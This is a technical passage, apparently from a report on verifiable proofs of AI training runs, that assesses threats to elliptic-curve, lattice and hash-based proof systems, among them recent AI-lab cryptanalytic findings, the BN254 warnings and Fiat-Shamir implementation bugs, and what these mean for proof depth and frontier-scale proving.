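A large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to compute discrete logarithms on any elliptic curve. In March 2026 Google estimated that doing so on a 256-bit curve would take 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits and 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected qubit built from many physical ones, and Toffoli gates are the operations that account for much of the running time. Google withheld the circuit but published a zero-knowledge proof that it exists.

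Simon (2026), in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, asked a post-quantum mailing list whether anyone had independently reviewed Google's estimate for the attack. In the replies, Ivezic compared it with two other estimates, one needing about 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, and the other about 200 million gates but 2,500 qubits. Marcel Tiepelt found Google's figures unsurprising, given a detailed public estimate for RSA from the year before. Jeffrey Burdges was more sceptical and suspected, without having checked, that the zero-knowledge proof reveals little about how the circuit handles one of the two curve points it adds.

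Circuit designs have improved since then. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) describes a public challenge in which more than 100 people worked on one key operation of the attack. In about two months they reduced its score, measured as qubits times gates, by 86%. The resulting circuit needs 1,151 logical qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates, but the full attack repeats the operation many times, so this gate count can't be compared with Google's 70 to 90 million.

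Eli Ben-Sasson, whose company StarkWare took part, argues that every forecast for such an attack should now be earlier. That is fair for circuits, but hardware is probably the bigger obstacle. In April, Ivezic put the longest error-corrected computation demonstrated by then at about 10,000 operations. Google's circuit needs 7,000 to 9,000 times as many.

All the curves in Nova's library use numbers of roughly 256 bits, so a quantum computer that could break one could also break the others. Longer numbers would help only a little, because doubling their length increases the work for Shor's algorithm only about eightfold.

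### The undisclosed weaknesses

The more urgent worry is an attack with ordinary computers. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told agencies that run national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten encryption*, the NSA described new discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat". The steps the NSA asked for include an inventory of vulnerable cryptography and plans to replace hardware, according to MeriTalk. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

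Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their findings. Researchers at each company had separately discovered flaws in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in software. The companies said the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

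The statement doesn't name the cryptography in question. It is probably the older public-key systems (RSA, elliptic curves or both), since the companies recommend post-quantum standards because they rely on different mathematics. This is an inference, and it doesn't establish how much work an attack would take.

On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation told users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, to withdraw their money because BN254 is no longer secure against ordinary computers. The Block reports that Justin Drake, one of the two researchers behind the warning, thinks practical attacks are "within reach of well-resourced adversaries". He sees a material chance that forging a proof would cost far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars in Tornado Cash. Neither Drake nor the Foundation said who had found the weakness or how the attack works.

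### BN254, Grumpkin and curves without pairings

BN254 was already weaker than other curves of its size because it supports pairings. A pairing e takes two curve points to an element of a much larger finite field, and it satisfies

e(a·P, Q) = e(P, Q)ᵃ.

An attacker who wants to find a from the points P and a·P can therefore compute both pairings and solve for the exponent in the finite field instead. For BN254, that field's elements have about 3,000 bits, but discrete logarithms are easier to compute in a finite field than on a well-chosen curve of the same size, so this method can be faster.

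Cryptographers measure security in bits, and each bit lost halves the attacker's work. Modern systems usually aim for 128 bits. In another report by The Block, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin puts BN254 at about 78 bits before any new discovery and guesses that it "might drop to" around 60. A thousand machines that each try a billion possibilities per second would need almost 10,000 years to try 2⁷⁸ possibilities and two weeks to try 2⁶⁰.

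Buterin's lower figure depends on rumour. People with direct knowledge have not spoken publicly, but what Buterin calls "whisper networks", which had been right about some earlier revelations, suggest that elliptic curves in general are significantly weaker than cryptographers thought. Ian Miers, a cryptographer at the University of Maryland, had heard the same, but only third-hand. Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of Ledger, objected that even the 78 bits appear to come from estimates that nobody has reviewed and that leave out the huge memory an attack would need. Ariel Gabizon, the co-designer of ProtoGalaxy, saw no reason why the old weakness should add to a new one. His objection seems good, because the attack through pairings and a direct attack on the curve are different methods, and an attacker might have to pick whichever takes less work.

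Even so, new training proofs should not use BN254. A developer or state that wanted to forge one would plausibly have the budget Drake has in mind. Nova's main circuit commits to its witness on BN254, so an attacker who can break that curve can forge the optimizer steps without breaking Grumpkin, the other curve in the cycle. It therefore helps little that Grumpkin has no useful pairing and isn't covered by the Foundation's warning.

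Nova's library also supports the Pasta curves and the secp/secq cycle, neither of which offers the pairing shortcut. No published classical attack comes close to breaking these curves, and no official has named them. If the rumours are right, they too have lost some of their 128 bits of security, and outsiders can't tell how many. A developer could switch to either without changing the folding scheme, but would have to give up HyperKZG.

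The warning also applies to provers that don't fold. Some hash-based systems finish with a small elliptic-curve proof, often on BN254, and that proof is now their weakest part. Sharma's training protocol uses KZG commitments, which require a pairing-friendly curve. BLS12-381, the usual alternative to BN254, has the same kind of extra structure, and Buterin no longer considers it comfortably safe.

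### What becomes of proofs already issued

An elliptic-curve proof is evidence because nobody could have forged it when it was made. Once someone can break elliptic-curve cryptography, a verifier can't tell a new forgery from a genuine proof. An old proof keeps its value only if the verifier can show that it existed before the break. A developer can make this possible by publishing a hash of the proof and its public inputs somewhere nobody can change the date. An elliptic-curve signature on the date wouldn't be enough, because the same break would let people forge it.

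The date of the break is also uncertain. The labs found their weaknesses in "recent months" and are not publishing the exact timeline, and somebody else may have found them earlier. This is a particular problem for training proofs because a regulator would want them from frontier developers, and two of those developers hold the undisclosed findings. Nothing suggests that either has forged anything, but the proofs are meant to let a regulator check a training run without having to trust the developer.

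Breaking the curve threatens the secrecy of old proofs less than their soundness. In the example above, each possible error value has exactly one mask that gives the digest 184, so an attacker who computes every logarithm still can't tell which value the prover used. A broken curve therefore doesn't reveal the weights behind a properly masked commitment, whereas an adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The whole proof also stays secret if the masks in its other messages hide the values as completely.

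To replace a doubtful proof, the developer would have to prove the run again with another proof system. This requires the data, the random seed and enough saved states to repeat the training, and it takes about as much proving time as the first attempt. Making a hash-based proof that the old accumulator is valid would not work, because an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can produce valid openings for false accumulators, and the new proof would certify those too. If the curve is broken partway through a run, the developer therefore has to restart the proof from the beginning, or from a checkpoint that the verifier recorded before the break.

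The new proof must also be about the same data and weights. If the developer published a Merkle root made with a standard hash, that root is still binding and can be used in the new proof. If the only digest is a Pedersen commitment, a developer who can compute discrete logarithms could open it to a different dataset, so the two proofs might not be about the same data. Publishing ordinary hashes alongside the curve commitments from the start avoids this problem and takes little extra work.

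Tornado Cash's designers wrote the BN254 curve permanently into its software, so its verifier can't be changed and will go on accepting forged proofs. Railgun, a similar service, can be upgraded by a vote within seven days. A treaty that fixed one curve in its verification procedure would have the same problem as Tornado Cash.

### A faster quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. The main paper, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices and Module Lattices of Small Rank*, concerns rings with the rule Xⁿ = −1, where n is a power of two. Many lattice folding schemes use such a ring. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic also released a version of the main claims in the proof-checking language Lean 4.

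The algorithm applies to some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Learning with Errors (LWE) is the problem of finding a secret vector s from many random vectors a and the values a·s + e, where each e is a small random error. Ring-LWE replaces the numbers with polynomials of n coefficients, and Module-LWE uses vectors of k such polynomials, where k is the rank.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as roughly n to the power poly(k)·log n, where k is the rank and poly(k) is some polynomial in it. For a fixed rank, this grows far more slowly than an exponential. With constants ignored, n to the power log₂ n is 2⁶⁴ for n = 256 and 2⁸¹ for n = 512, while 2ⁿ goes from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². But a higher rank increases the running time. If the polynomial were k³, for example, going from rank 1 to rank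 3 would multiply the exponent by 27.

The attack is infeasible at practical sizes. The Review Group estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the NIST standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and they are already out of reach. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the advantage appears only when n is extremely large, while standardized schemes use 256, 512 or 1,024. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach higher security levels by raising k and leaving n at 256, and the new algorithm does badly as k grows.

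How much the result matters depends on whether it can be improved. The Review Group, which MeriTalk describes as 21 independent cryptographers, expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed for practical attacks. Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, thinks the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether somebody can improve the dependence on the rank. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that the attack is relevant only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available, though its long-term confidence in structured lattices has fallen.

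The Review Group also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are. The group doesn't estimate how much computation the attacks need, so their effect on parameters used in practice is unclear.

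### Does the algorithm reach Module-SIS?

Folding relies on the hardness of Module-SIS, the problem of finding a short nonzero vector w with A·w = 0 modulo q. The Review Group names Ring-LWE and Module-LWE as targets of the new algorithm but doesn't mention Module-SIS, so its assessment doesn't settle whether Module-SIS is still hard.

LWE and SIS are closely related, but an attack on one isn't automatically an attack on the other. The toy matrix from earlier, (13, 29, 44, 71) modulo 97, has the short solution (2, 0, 0, 1). Suppose the LWE secret is 5. Without errors, the samples for 13 and 71 would be 65 and 64. Errors of 1 and −1 change them to 66 and 63. Combining these with the short solution gives 2·66 + 63 = 195, or 1 modulo 97. The secret cancels, leaving only a small combination of the errors. With random numbers instead of LWE samples, the result would usually be large. Whoever can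 solve SIS can therefore recognize LWE samples, but recovering an LWE secret doesn't by itself produce a short w.

The result could still carry over to Module-SIS. The solutions of A·w = 0 modulo q form a module lattice, so a general method for finding short vectors in such lattices would apply to Module-SIS if the vectors it finds are short enough. *Beyond LWE* (2026) also recounts that Langlois and Stehlé proved both Module-LWE and Module-SIS at least as hard as certain problems on module lattices. If those problems turn out to be easier than cryptographers believed, the theorem will remain true but give less assurance that Module-SIS is hard.

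The new algorithm seems poorly suited to the parameters that folding schemes use. Elements of LatticeFold's rings typically have 64 coefficients, a quarter as many as in ML-KEM. To get 1,024 equations with such a ring, the matrix A needs 16 rows, and an attacker has to combine at least 17 columns before a short solution is likely to exist. The relevant lattice then has rank 17 or more, whereas the smallest version of ML-KEM has k = 2. The rank appears in the exponent of the algorithm's running time, so even a version that solved Module-SIS would probably be slower here than methods that ignore the ring structure. The result as stated doesn't cover Nethermind's implementation, which uses a ring with 24 coefficients, because 24 isn't a power of two.

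Module-SIS still stands for folding, though its long-term security is less certain than it was a month earlier. A cautious developer could add rows to the matrix, in line with the Review Group's advice to choose the highest security level an application can support. Doubling the rows roughly doubles the work for each commitment.

### Unstructured lattices and Lova

Anthropic's other three papers instead increased the company's confidence in unstructured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The Review Group agrees that they strengthen the theory behind such lattices. It also considers Anthropic's unsuccessful search for better quantum attacks on unstructured systems to be meaningful evidence. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, Buterin agrees that the results affect Ring-LWE and Module-LWE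 but not plain LWE.

This supports the assumption behind Lova, the folding scheme that relies on plain SIS, though it doesn't make Lova faster. The support is indirect because the statements are about unstructured lattices in general and mainstream systems, and Lova is a research design with its own parameters.

*Beyond LWE* describes Module-LWE as lying between Ring-LWE, with a single polynomial, and plain LWE, where each polynomial has only one coefficient. Module-SIS has a similar range, so a developer who distrusted structure could use shorter polynomials and more rows. Folding would then be slower, because it also uses the ring to get enough small challenges. With 16 coefficients instead of 64, there are only 43 million such challenges, and a cheating prover could search through them in seconds. The scheme would have to fold several times in parallel to compensate, and Lova is slow because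 of this repetition.

### The proximity conjectures behind FRI

Buterin wants Ethereum to move to hashes, and sees "strong theoretical reasons" for them to be less vulnerable. Elliptic-curve and lattice systems also depend on hashes, because they use Fiat–Shamir to generate their random challenges, so a broken hash would undermine all three families. Unlike the other two, hash-based systems also rely on error-correcting codes, and some of the mathematics there has turned out to be wrong.

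FRI and Arc combine lists at random and test only the result. This is safe if, for almost every random number, combining a list that differs from every codeword in many places gives a result that also does. Mathematicians have proved this for differences in up to a fraction 1 − √ρ of the places, where ρ is the rate. Many systems assumed that it holds almost up to 1 − ρ, the largest fraction possible. In the earlier example with eight values and polynomials of degree at most 3, any four values determine a polynomial, so every list differs from some codeword in at most half the places.

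The assumption affects how many spot checks a proof needs, because a list with more wrong values is easier to catch. The numbers below are for 128-bit security and leave out some smaller corrections.

| Rate | Checks with the proved limit, 1 − √ρ | Checks with the conjectured limit, 1 − ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 256 | 128 |
| 1/8 | 86 | 43 |
| 1/16 | 64 | 32 |

In late 2025 researchers refuted the strongest form of the conjecture, which extended up to 1 − ρ. MPost reported that December that the research had reduced the effective security margin of many systems. This setback differs from the one with BN254 because the counterexamples show that the old security estimate is unjustified but don't give a cheating prover a way to forge a proof. For a system with 34 checks at a rate of 1/8, the old estimate was about 100 bits of security, but only about 50 bits are proven. Its real security probably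 lies between the two.

The repair is also simpler, because the prover can make more checks and stop relying on the conjecture. The Ethereum Foundation set two deadlines on the way to its 128-bit target. Teams had until the end of February 2026 to adopt SoundCalc, a tool that estimates every system's security in the same way, and until the end of May to reach 100 bits of proven security with final proofs under 600 kilobytes.

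The extra work is small for a training run. Arc would need 64 checks instead of 32, which would increase its folding circuit from about 0.03% to 0.06% of a billion-constraint step. The final proof would also grow, because each check needs its own Merkle path. The proved bounds get weaker as the lists get longer, so a very large step may need random numbers from a larger field than the pairs of 64-bit numbers that Plonky2 uses.

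### Poseidon and ordinary hashes

The remaining assumption is that the hash is secure, which depends on the hash chosen. Ethereum dropped Poseidon in August, although no published attack forced it to. The doubts about Poseidon come from its simple algebra, which also makes it efficient inside a circuit. After one round, each output is a polynomial of degree 7 in the inputs, and after 30 rounds the degree can be as high as 7³⁰, or about 2·10²⁵. A polynomial of that degree is too large to handle directly, but an attacker can look for a shortcut through the equations. SHA-256 mixes bit operations with ordinary addition and has no such compact equations over a large field.

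A practical way to find Poseidon collisions would be about as bad for a training proof as a broken curve. A developer who had two training states with the same digest could finish one optimizer step with the first and begin the next step with the second. Two datasets with the same Merkle root would allow a similar swap. Many folding circuits are also exposed, since they use Poseidon or a similar hash to link their steps.

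Replacing Poseidon with SHA-256 in an ordinary circuit would require far more constraints. The 24 GB state of a billion-weight model fills 375 million blocks of 64 bytes. At 25,000 constraints per block, hashing it once would take over nine trillion constraints, thousands of times as many as a billion-constraint training step. But Flock, the new prover for standard hashes, proved 660,000 BLAKE3 hashes per second on ten cores. At that speed, and with one block per hash, a pass over the state would take just under ten minutes. Each optimizer step needs two passes, so proving the state hashes for a 100,000-step run would take one machine almost four years, or a thousand machines less than a day and a half.

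## Does the guarantee survive a million steps?

The guarantee holds for a million steps only if the commitments remain unbroken, the small chances of error at each step add up to a small total, and the security proof covers the whole chain. The total chance of error is small, but for most practical schemes the existing security proofs don't cover a chain that long.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose each step has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of letting a false claim through, for instance because the random number r takes one of its few bad values. One such failure is enough for a false run to pass. The chance of a failure somewhere in the run is at most the sum of the chances for all the steps, so for a million steps (about 2²⁰) it is at most 2²⁰·2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻¹⁰⁸. Doubling the length of the run doubles this bound, which reduces security by one bit.

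With Fiat–Shamir, a cheating prover who privately tries 2⁶⁰ false messages, each with a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of passing, succeeds with probability of about 2⁻⁶⁸. A longer run barely changes this probability, because each try tests one message at one step. Error is therefore a minor problem for long chains, except in schemes like the one in *Accumulation Without Homomorphism*, where a prover can deliberately build up undetected errors from fold to fold.

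### Why extraction limits the depth

Knowledge soundness requires an extractor that could recover the data and weights behind every step from any successful prover. If the claimed run was false, the extractor would find two different openings of one commitment, which nobody should be able to do. This argument works only if the extractor is fast. An extractor that needs 2²⁰⁰ operations could break the commitment by brute force, so finding two openings would not rule out a cheating prover.

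Nova's extractor undoes one fold by running the prover three times with different values of the challenge r. To undo the fold before that, it needs the earlier accumulator for three different challenges, and recovering each one takes three runs. Two folds therefore take nine runs, and k folds take 3ᵏ. The number of runs exceeds 2¹²⁸ at 81 folds and has 477,122 digits at a million folds. These are low estimates, because a dishonest prover may fail in many of the runs.

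The running time of some extractors grows even faster. If undoing one level squares the running time, a prover that takes 2⁴⁰ operations leads to an extractor that takes 2⁸⁰ after one level and 2¹⁶⁰ after two. Theorems about such extractors cover only constant depth, a depth that stays fixed as the security level rises. A million is a constant, so these theorems formally cover a million steps, but the bound they give at that depth is useless. Hall-Andersen and Nielsen, in *On Valiant’s Conjecture*, note that designers of practical schemes largely ignore how running time grows with repeated extraction and show only that extraction works for a single level.

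Nobody knows whether deep chains are insecure or whether the proof methods are too weak to show that they're secure. *When Can We Incrementally Prove Computations of Arbitrary Depth?* (Campanelli, Fiore and Pancholi, 2025) shows that if a scheme loses its normal security once the depth grows beyond a constant, it can't keep even a weak guarantee, such as stopping one forgery in a thousand, at any growing depth. But no attack on a practical scheme has come from depth alone, and some evidence suggests that depth isn't harmful in itself. An earlier abstract by Campanelli, Fiore and Pancholi (2025) describes a recursive construction that stays secure at any depth with ordinary extractors because it aims for a weaker property. A prover commits to a large dataset and proves the result of a computation on it, and the scheme guarantees only that nobody can prove two different results for the same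 commitment.

That might be enough for some training proofs. If the regulator knows the developer computed the data commitment honestly, a valid proof for the true weights could exist, so a proof for any other weights would be the forbidden second result. If the developer may have made up the commitment, the regulator still needs knowledge soundness.

### Trees and single-run extractors

Valiant used a tree because its low depth limits the extractor's work. A binary tree over 2²⁰ steps has a depth of 20. If each merge takes three runs to undo, the extractor needs 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, runs of the prover. That is roughly 2³², so if breaking the commitment takes 2¹²⁸ operations, the theorem still rules out forgers who use fewer than about 2⁹⁶ operations.

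The tree has to extend down to single steps. In the earlier example, 1,000 machines each fold a chain of 100 steps before ten rounds of merging, so the depth is 110, and 3¹¹⁰ is about 2¹⁷⁴. If each machine also merges its own steps in a tree, the total depth falls to 17. Each machine then has to keep up to seven accumulators instead of one, which takes about 224 GB for an elliptic-curve scheme with a billion constraints per step. The extra merges add little proving time.

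Campanelli and colleagues offer another way to extend a proof to greater depths, which they call depth boosting. It converts any IVC scheme that is secure for d steps into one that is secure for d^ρ steps. With ρ = 2, a scheme with a useful bound at 1,000 steps would cover a million. Going from constant to polynomial depth adds only a logarithmic overhead.

Straight-line extraction avoids rerunning the prover. It can be done in the random oracle model, which treats the hash as a random function that the prover can compute only by querying an oracle. The extractor keeps a list of the queries and answers. Given a Merkle root, it looks up which two hashes the prover combined to get it, then looks those up in turn, until it reaches the data. The work for a million steps then adds up instead of multiplying, so the depth no longer matters much. Chiesa, Guan, Samocha and Yogev analysed recursive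 proofs of this type in 2024 for computations of unbounded depth.

Lists of hash queries don't reveal what is inside an elliptic-curve commitment. For these commitments, cryptographers often use the algebraic group model, which assumes that anyone who outputs a curve point also knows how to build it from the points they were given. An extractor can read the witness from that information. But in a recursive proof, the extractor gets the inner proof's points from the outer proof's witness, where they are just numbers with no record of how they were built. *On Composing AGM-Secure Functionalities with Cryptographic Proofs* (Campanelli, Fiore and Pancholi, 2025) gives a general method for such cases. The method yields IVC of unbounded depth from Groth16 and Marlin, two well-known SNARKs that the 2024 analysis doesn't cover.

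### The hash inside the circuit

Valiant pointed out a conflict that remains even with a perfect extractor. The security proof treats the hash as a random oracle, but the circuit for the next step has to contain the hash's code.

Having the circuit query the oracle and then proving that it received the right answers doesn't repair the problem in general, as Goldwasser and Kalai explain. A cheating prover can run the computation correctly except for one wrong oracle answer, which may change the result. The verifier can find the error only by making the same query, and a fast verifier can't repeat every query. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no succinct argument, even an interactive one, avoids this problem if the verifier may make only a small share of the computation's queries.

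That result still left open some cleverer design that uses a random oracle without proving statements about it. Hall-Andersen and Nielsen ruled out a large class of such designs. Their theorem applies when a scheme meets all of these conditions:

- Each step takes in new private data, and the verifier sees only a short public statement.
- The information that the prover passes from step to step, and the verifier's running time, grow at most polynomially with the logarithm of the number of steps.
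- Each step is zero-knowledge in a particular sense. Given a correct state and proof for one step, a simulator can fake the next proof without that step's private data, by changing some of the oracle's answers.
- Either the scheme has knowledge soundness, with one extractor that works against every efficient prover, and collision-resistant hashes exist, or it has ordinary soundness and a certain kind of perfectly binding commitment exists.

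The version with collision-resistant hashes uses a computation that hashes together a long list of random values, one per step. Nobody should be able to make an accepted proof without knowing every value, because the extractor could otherwise recover a value that the prover never had, which would break the hash. But the simulator can fake the proof for any one step without its value. A later verifier has to reject the fake, which it can do only by querying the oracle at a point whose answer the simulator changed. Because this is true for every step, some verifier would have to make on the order of a million queries after a million steps, so checking the proof would no longer be quick.

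A training proof meets the first condition, since each optimizer step uses a batch that the verifier never sees. It doesn't have to meet the zero-knowledge condition, because a developer who folds in-house needs only the final proof to hide the weights. Nova's intermediate accumulators aren't private anyway. Lacking zero-knowledge probably does little to avoid the impossibility result, since Hall-Andersen and Nielsen also prove a version without it in an earlier version of the paper. That proof assumes that the extractor treats the prover as a black box, and that one can predict with some success whether each of the prover's queries to the oracle is new. They believe that the assumption about new queries is only an artefact of their method.

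The theorem gives no attack on existing chains. They put a hash's actual code into the circuit, which the random oracle model doesn't allow. The theorem does show that a proof in the standard random oracle model, even with ordinary computational assumptions added, can't fully justify schemes in this class. Users of such a chain also have to assume that the real hash behaves well in both roles. Hall-Andersen and Nielsen leave the question open for deterministic computations without private data.

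### Proofs from other assumptions

*IVC in the Open-and-sign Random Oracle Model* (Maller, Mohnblatt and Zapico, 2025) changes the oracle so that it signs its answers. A circuit can then check a signature instead of recomputing the hash, and the model also allows straight-line extraction. The paper proves that HyperNova, run over two curves, is secure in this model at any polynomial depth. This is the strongest result here for a practical folding scheme. But real implementations use an ordinary hash, which doesn't sign its outputs, so the theorem covers an idealized version. A regulator could in principle run a signing service during training, but everyone relying on the proof would then have to trust whoever held the signing key.

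Other researchers avoid oracles completely. Goldwasser and Kalai report that Paneth and Pass, as well as Devadas and colleagues, built IVC from Learning with Errors without limiting it to shallow chains. *Model-Generic Incrementally Verifiable Computation from Updatable BARGs*, by Aldema Tshuva and Oshman, extends this approach to other models of computation. These constructions are for deterministic computations. Training becomes deterministic if the verifier receives the whole dataset and the seed, but then the data aren't secret and the verifier has to read all of them.

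If each step may take in private data, Goldwasser and Kalai's proofs based on Learning with Errors grow with the memory the computation uses. The training state of a billion-weight model is 24 GB, so the proof could be larger than the model. *Incrementally Verifiable Computation for NP from Standard Assumptions* (Datta, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also allows private data, and its proof size depends on the size of the current state and only slightly on the number of steps.

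Hashing the state to shorten it wouldn't solve this problem. These schemes guarantee that a valid sequence of steps exists, not that the developer knows one, and a valid sequence would almost always exist between two short digests.

Datta and colleagues also rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equal-sized programs that compute the same function. Known methods are far too slow for a training step, so the value of the result is theoretical. It shows that IVC with private data isn't ruled out by a 2011 proof by Gentry and Wichs, as it had seemed to be. They proved that the usual kind of security proof can't derive strong SNARGs (like SNARKs, but without the knowledge guarantee) from assumptions that can be tested in a simple game.

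### False statements that pass Fiat–Shamir

For a long time, the known failures of Fiat–Shamir with a real hash involved protocols that researchers had designed to fail. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that an attacker can make a natural class of proof systems based on GKR accept false statements, whatever hash the systems use. GKR is the protocol behind Kaizen and several other training provers.

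The attacker has to choose the circuit. The circuit can contain the hash's code, so it can account for the challenges the verifier will later derive from that hash. The challenges are then no longer independent of the statement they are supposed to test. Security proofs in the random oracle model don't exclude this attack because a random oracle has no code to put in a circuit.

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to systems that generate their constraints from a program. If the conversion from program to constraints is flexible enough, an attacker who controls the program can prove false statements. The vulnerable systems include variants of Spartan, the SNARK that Nova's final proof adapts. Fenzi also proves that a simple change prevents this attack. If the system derives its first challenge from the generated constraints instead of the program, the proof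 is as secure as the underlying protocol for fixed constraints.

Both attacks probably fail against a fixed, public training circuit. If a regulator writes the step function, or publishes it long before the run, the developer can't add anything to it. Matrix products and AdamW updates aren't designed to predict a challenge. Choosing the data or the weights gives the developer much less freedom than choosing the circuit.

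There are reasons not to treat this as a guarantee. A chained proof contains the hash's code, because each step has to check the previous one. An honest circuit uses that code only to recompute old challenges, but nobody has proved that this use is safe. Symphony avoids the question by keeping these hashes outside the circuit. Frontier developers also write their own architectures and training code. If a compiler turns that code into constraints, or a zkVM runs it as a program, the developer has the kind of control that Fenzi's attacker needs. Testing F on sample inputs wouldn't reveal the problem, since a malicious circuit can give the same outputs as an honest one. The regulator would have to read the circuit or require one from an approved compiler.

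Security practitioners were mostly calm about the 2025 result. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls it exciting in theory but expects no practical attacks, because the situations are still "highly contrived" and extending the attack to natural ones is a separate question. A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)* also treats the result as theoretical, but says it should lead to a better understanding of the models. Fenzi's later extension makes the situations less contrived, since many systems now accept programs from strangers. Still, nobody has reported this failure in a natural circuit in a deployed system. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) works toward a version of the transformation that would be secure with a concrete hash.

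### Failures that did happen

Deployed systems have failed at Fiat–Shamir for a simpler reason. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes the same programming error in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Each system computed challenges without first hashing some of the values the challenges were meant to test, so a prover could learn the challenges before choosing those values.

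The sumcheck example from the first section shows why this is fatal. The true sum there was 10, modulo 101. Many systems save space by sending only part of each polynomial, say the constant term, and letting the verifier work out the rest from the claimed sum. Suppose the software forgets to hash that sum:

1. The prover sends a false constant term, 2 instead of 1, and receives the challenge 5.
2. To continue honestly from here, the prover needs the verifier to compute 41 as the next claim. If the claimed sum is H, the verifier computes 2 + 5·(H − 4).
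3. Setting this equal to 41 gives H = 32. The prover now claims that the sum is 32, and every later check passes.

OtterSec found that this kind of error could let an attacker "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. All six teams have fixed their systems. Four did so within a week of the report, and Ceno's team took about four months. The fix usually takes one or two lines of code. A verifier for training proofs has to hash the step function, the number of steps and every public digest before it computes the first challenge.

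OtterSec attributes the repeated mistake partly to academic papers, which usually describe protocols with a live verifier and leave the hashing to programmers. In layered software, the programmers of each layer may also assume that another layer does the hashing. Ordinary tests run an honest prover, so they don't find the gap. The 2023 flaw in Nova's library was likewise a missing check in code whose protocol nobody had fully written down. Given this record, a forged training proof is much more likely to come from a mistake in the verifier's software than from the depth of the chain or a specially built circuit.

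## Which approach fits a frontier training run?

None of the three families can yet prove every operation of a frontier run at a realistic cost, mainly because the run is so large. If a run takes 10²⁵ operations, roughly the EU AI Act's threshold for models with systemic risk, over a million optimizer steps, each step takes 10¹⁹ operations.

### Cutting a step into pieces

With one constraint per operation, a step has 10¹⁹ constraints. Nova's recursion adds about 10,000, or one part in 10¹⁵, so its fixed overhead is negligible. The real obstacle is the witness, which would fill 320 exabytes at 32 bytes per value. At the fastest rate quoted earlier for Nova (0.27 microseconds per constraint), one machine would need about 85,000 years to fold a single step.

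The prover must therefore cut each step into pieces. A piece of a billion operations could be the product of two 800 × 800 matrix blocks. With pieces of this size, each step takes 10¹⁰ folds and the whole run takes 10¹⁶. Nova's recursion adds 10²⁰ constraints, which is the same number as in ten of the run's million training steps.

Cutting the computation into pieces solves the memory problem, because the data for proving one piece fits on one server. The witness for a piece takes up 32 GB in an elliptic-curve scheme and about 2 GB in a lattice scheme that keeps witness entries below 2¹⁶. A hash-based prover needs 64 GB for its codewords at a rate of 1/8.

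Each block product reads and writes 1.9 million numbers, and the circuit must also check that the next piece uses the same ones. If hashing takes ten constraints per number, this check adds about 2% to the work. With pieces of only a million operations, it would add about 20%. At that size, Nova's recursion would add 1%, lattice folding would add about 10%, and a full hash-based verifier would double the work. *Folding Schemes* accordingly lists very small step circuits as a common mistake.

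Many machines can work on the pieces at once, because the developer already knows every intermediate value from training. A full AdamW state for a model with 100 billion weights takes 1.2 TB in 32-bit numbers. Saving every thousandth state would take 1.2 PB, and the machines could recompute the rest by repeating the training once. Merging 10¹⁶ pieces in a binary tree takes 54 levels. If undoing each merge takes three runs of the prover, as with Nova, the extractor needs about 2⁸⁶ runs, so the security theorem would guarantee very little.

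Each machine can fold thousands of pieces before sending anything to another, so the amount of data transferred depends on the number of machines. With 100,000 machines, merging their accumulators would move 3.2 petabytes with elliptic curves and 0.2 petabytes with lattices. Hash-based recursion would move only short proofs.

A streaming prover goes through the computation several times and keeps little of it in memory, so it doesn't need to cut the computation into pieces or use recursion. a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* announced plans for one that would prove programs of any length in under 2 GB of memory. *Folding Schemes*, by a co-author of Nova, describes streaming as more resource-intensive than folding in practice. A streaming prover would also have to repeat a step of 10¹⁹ operations on each pass.

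### The distance to a complete proof

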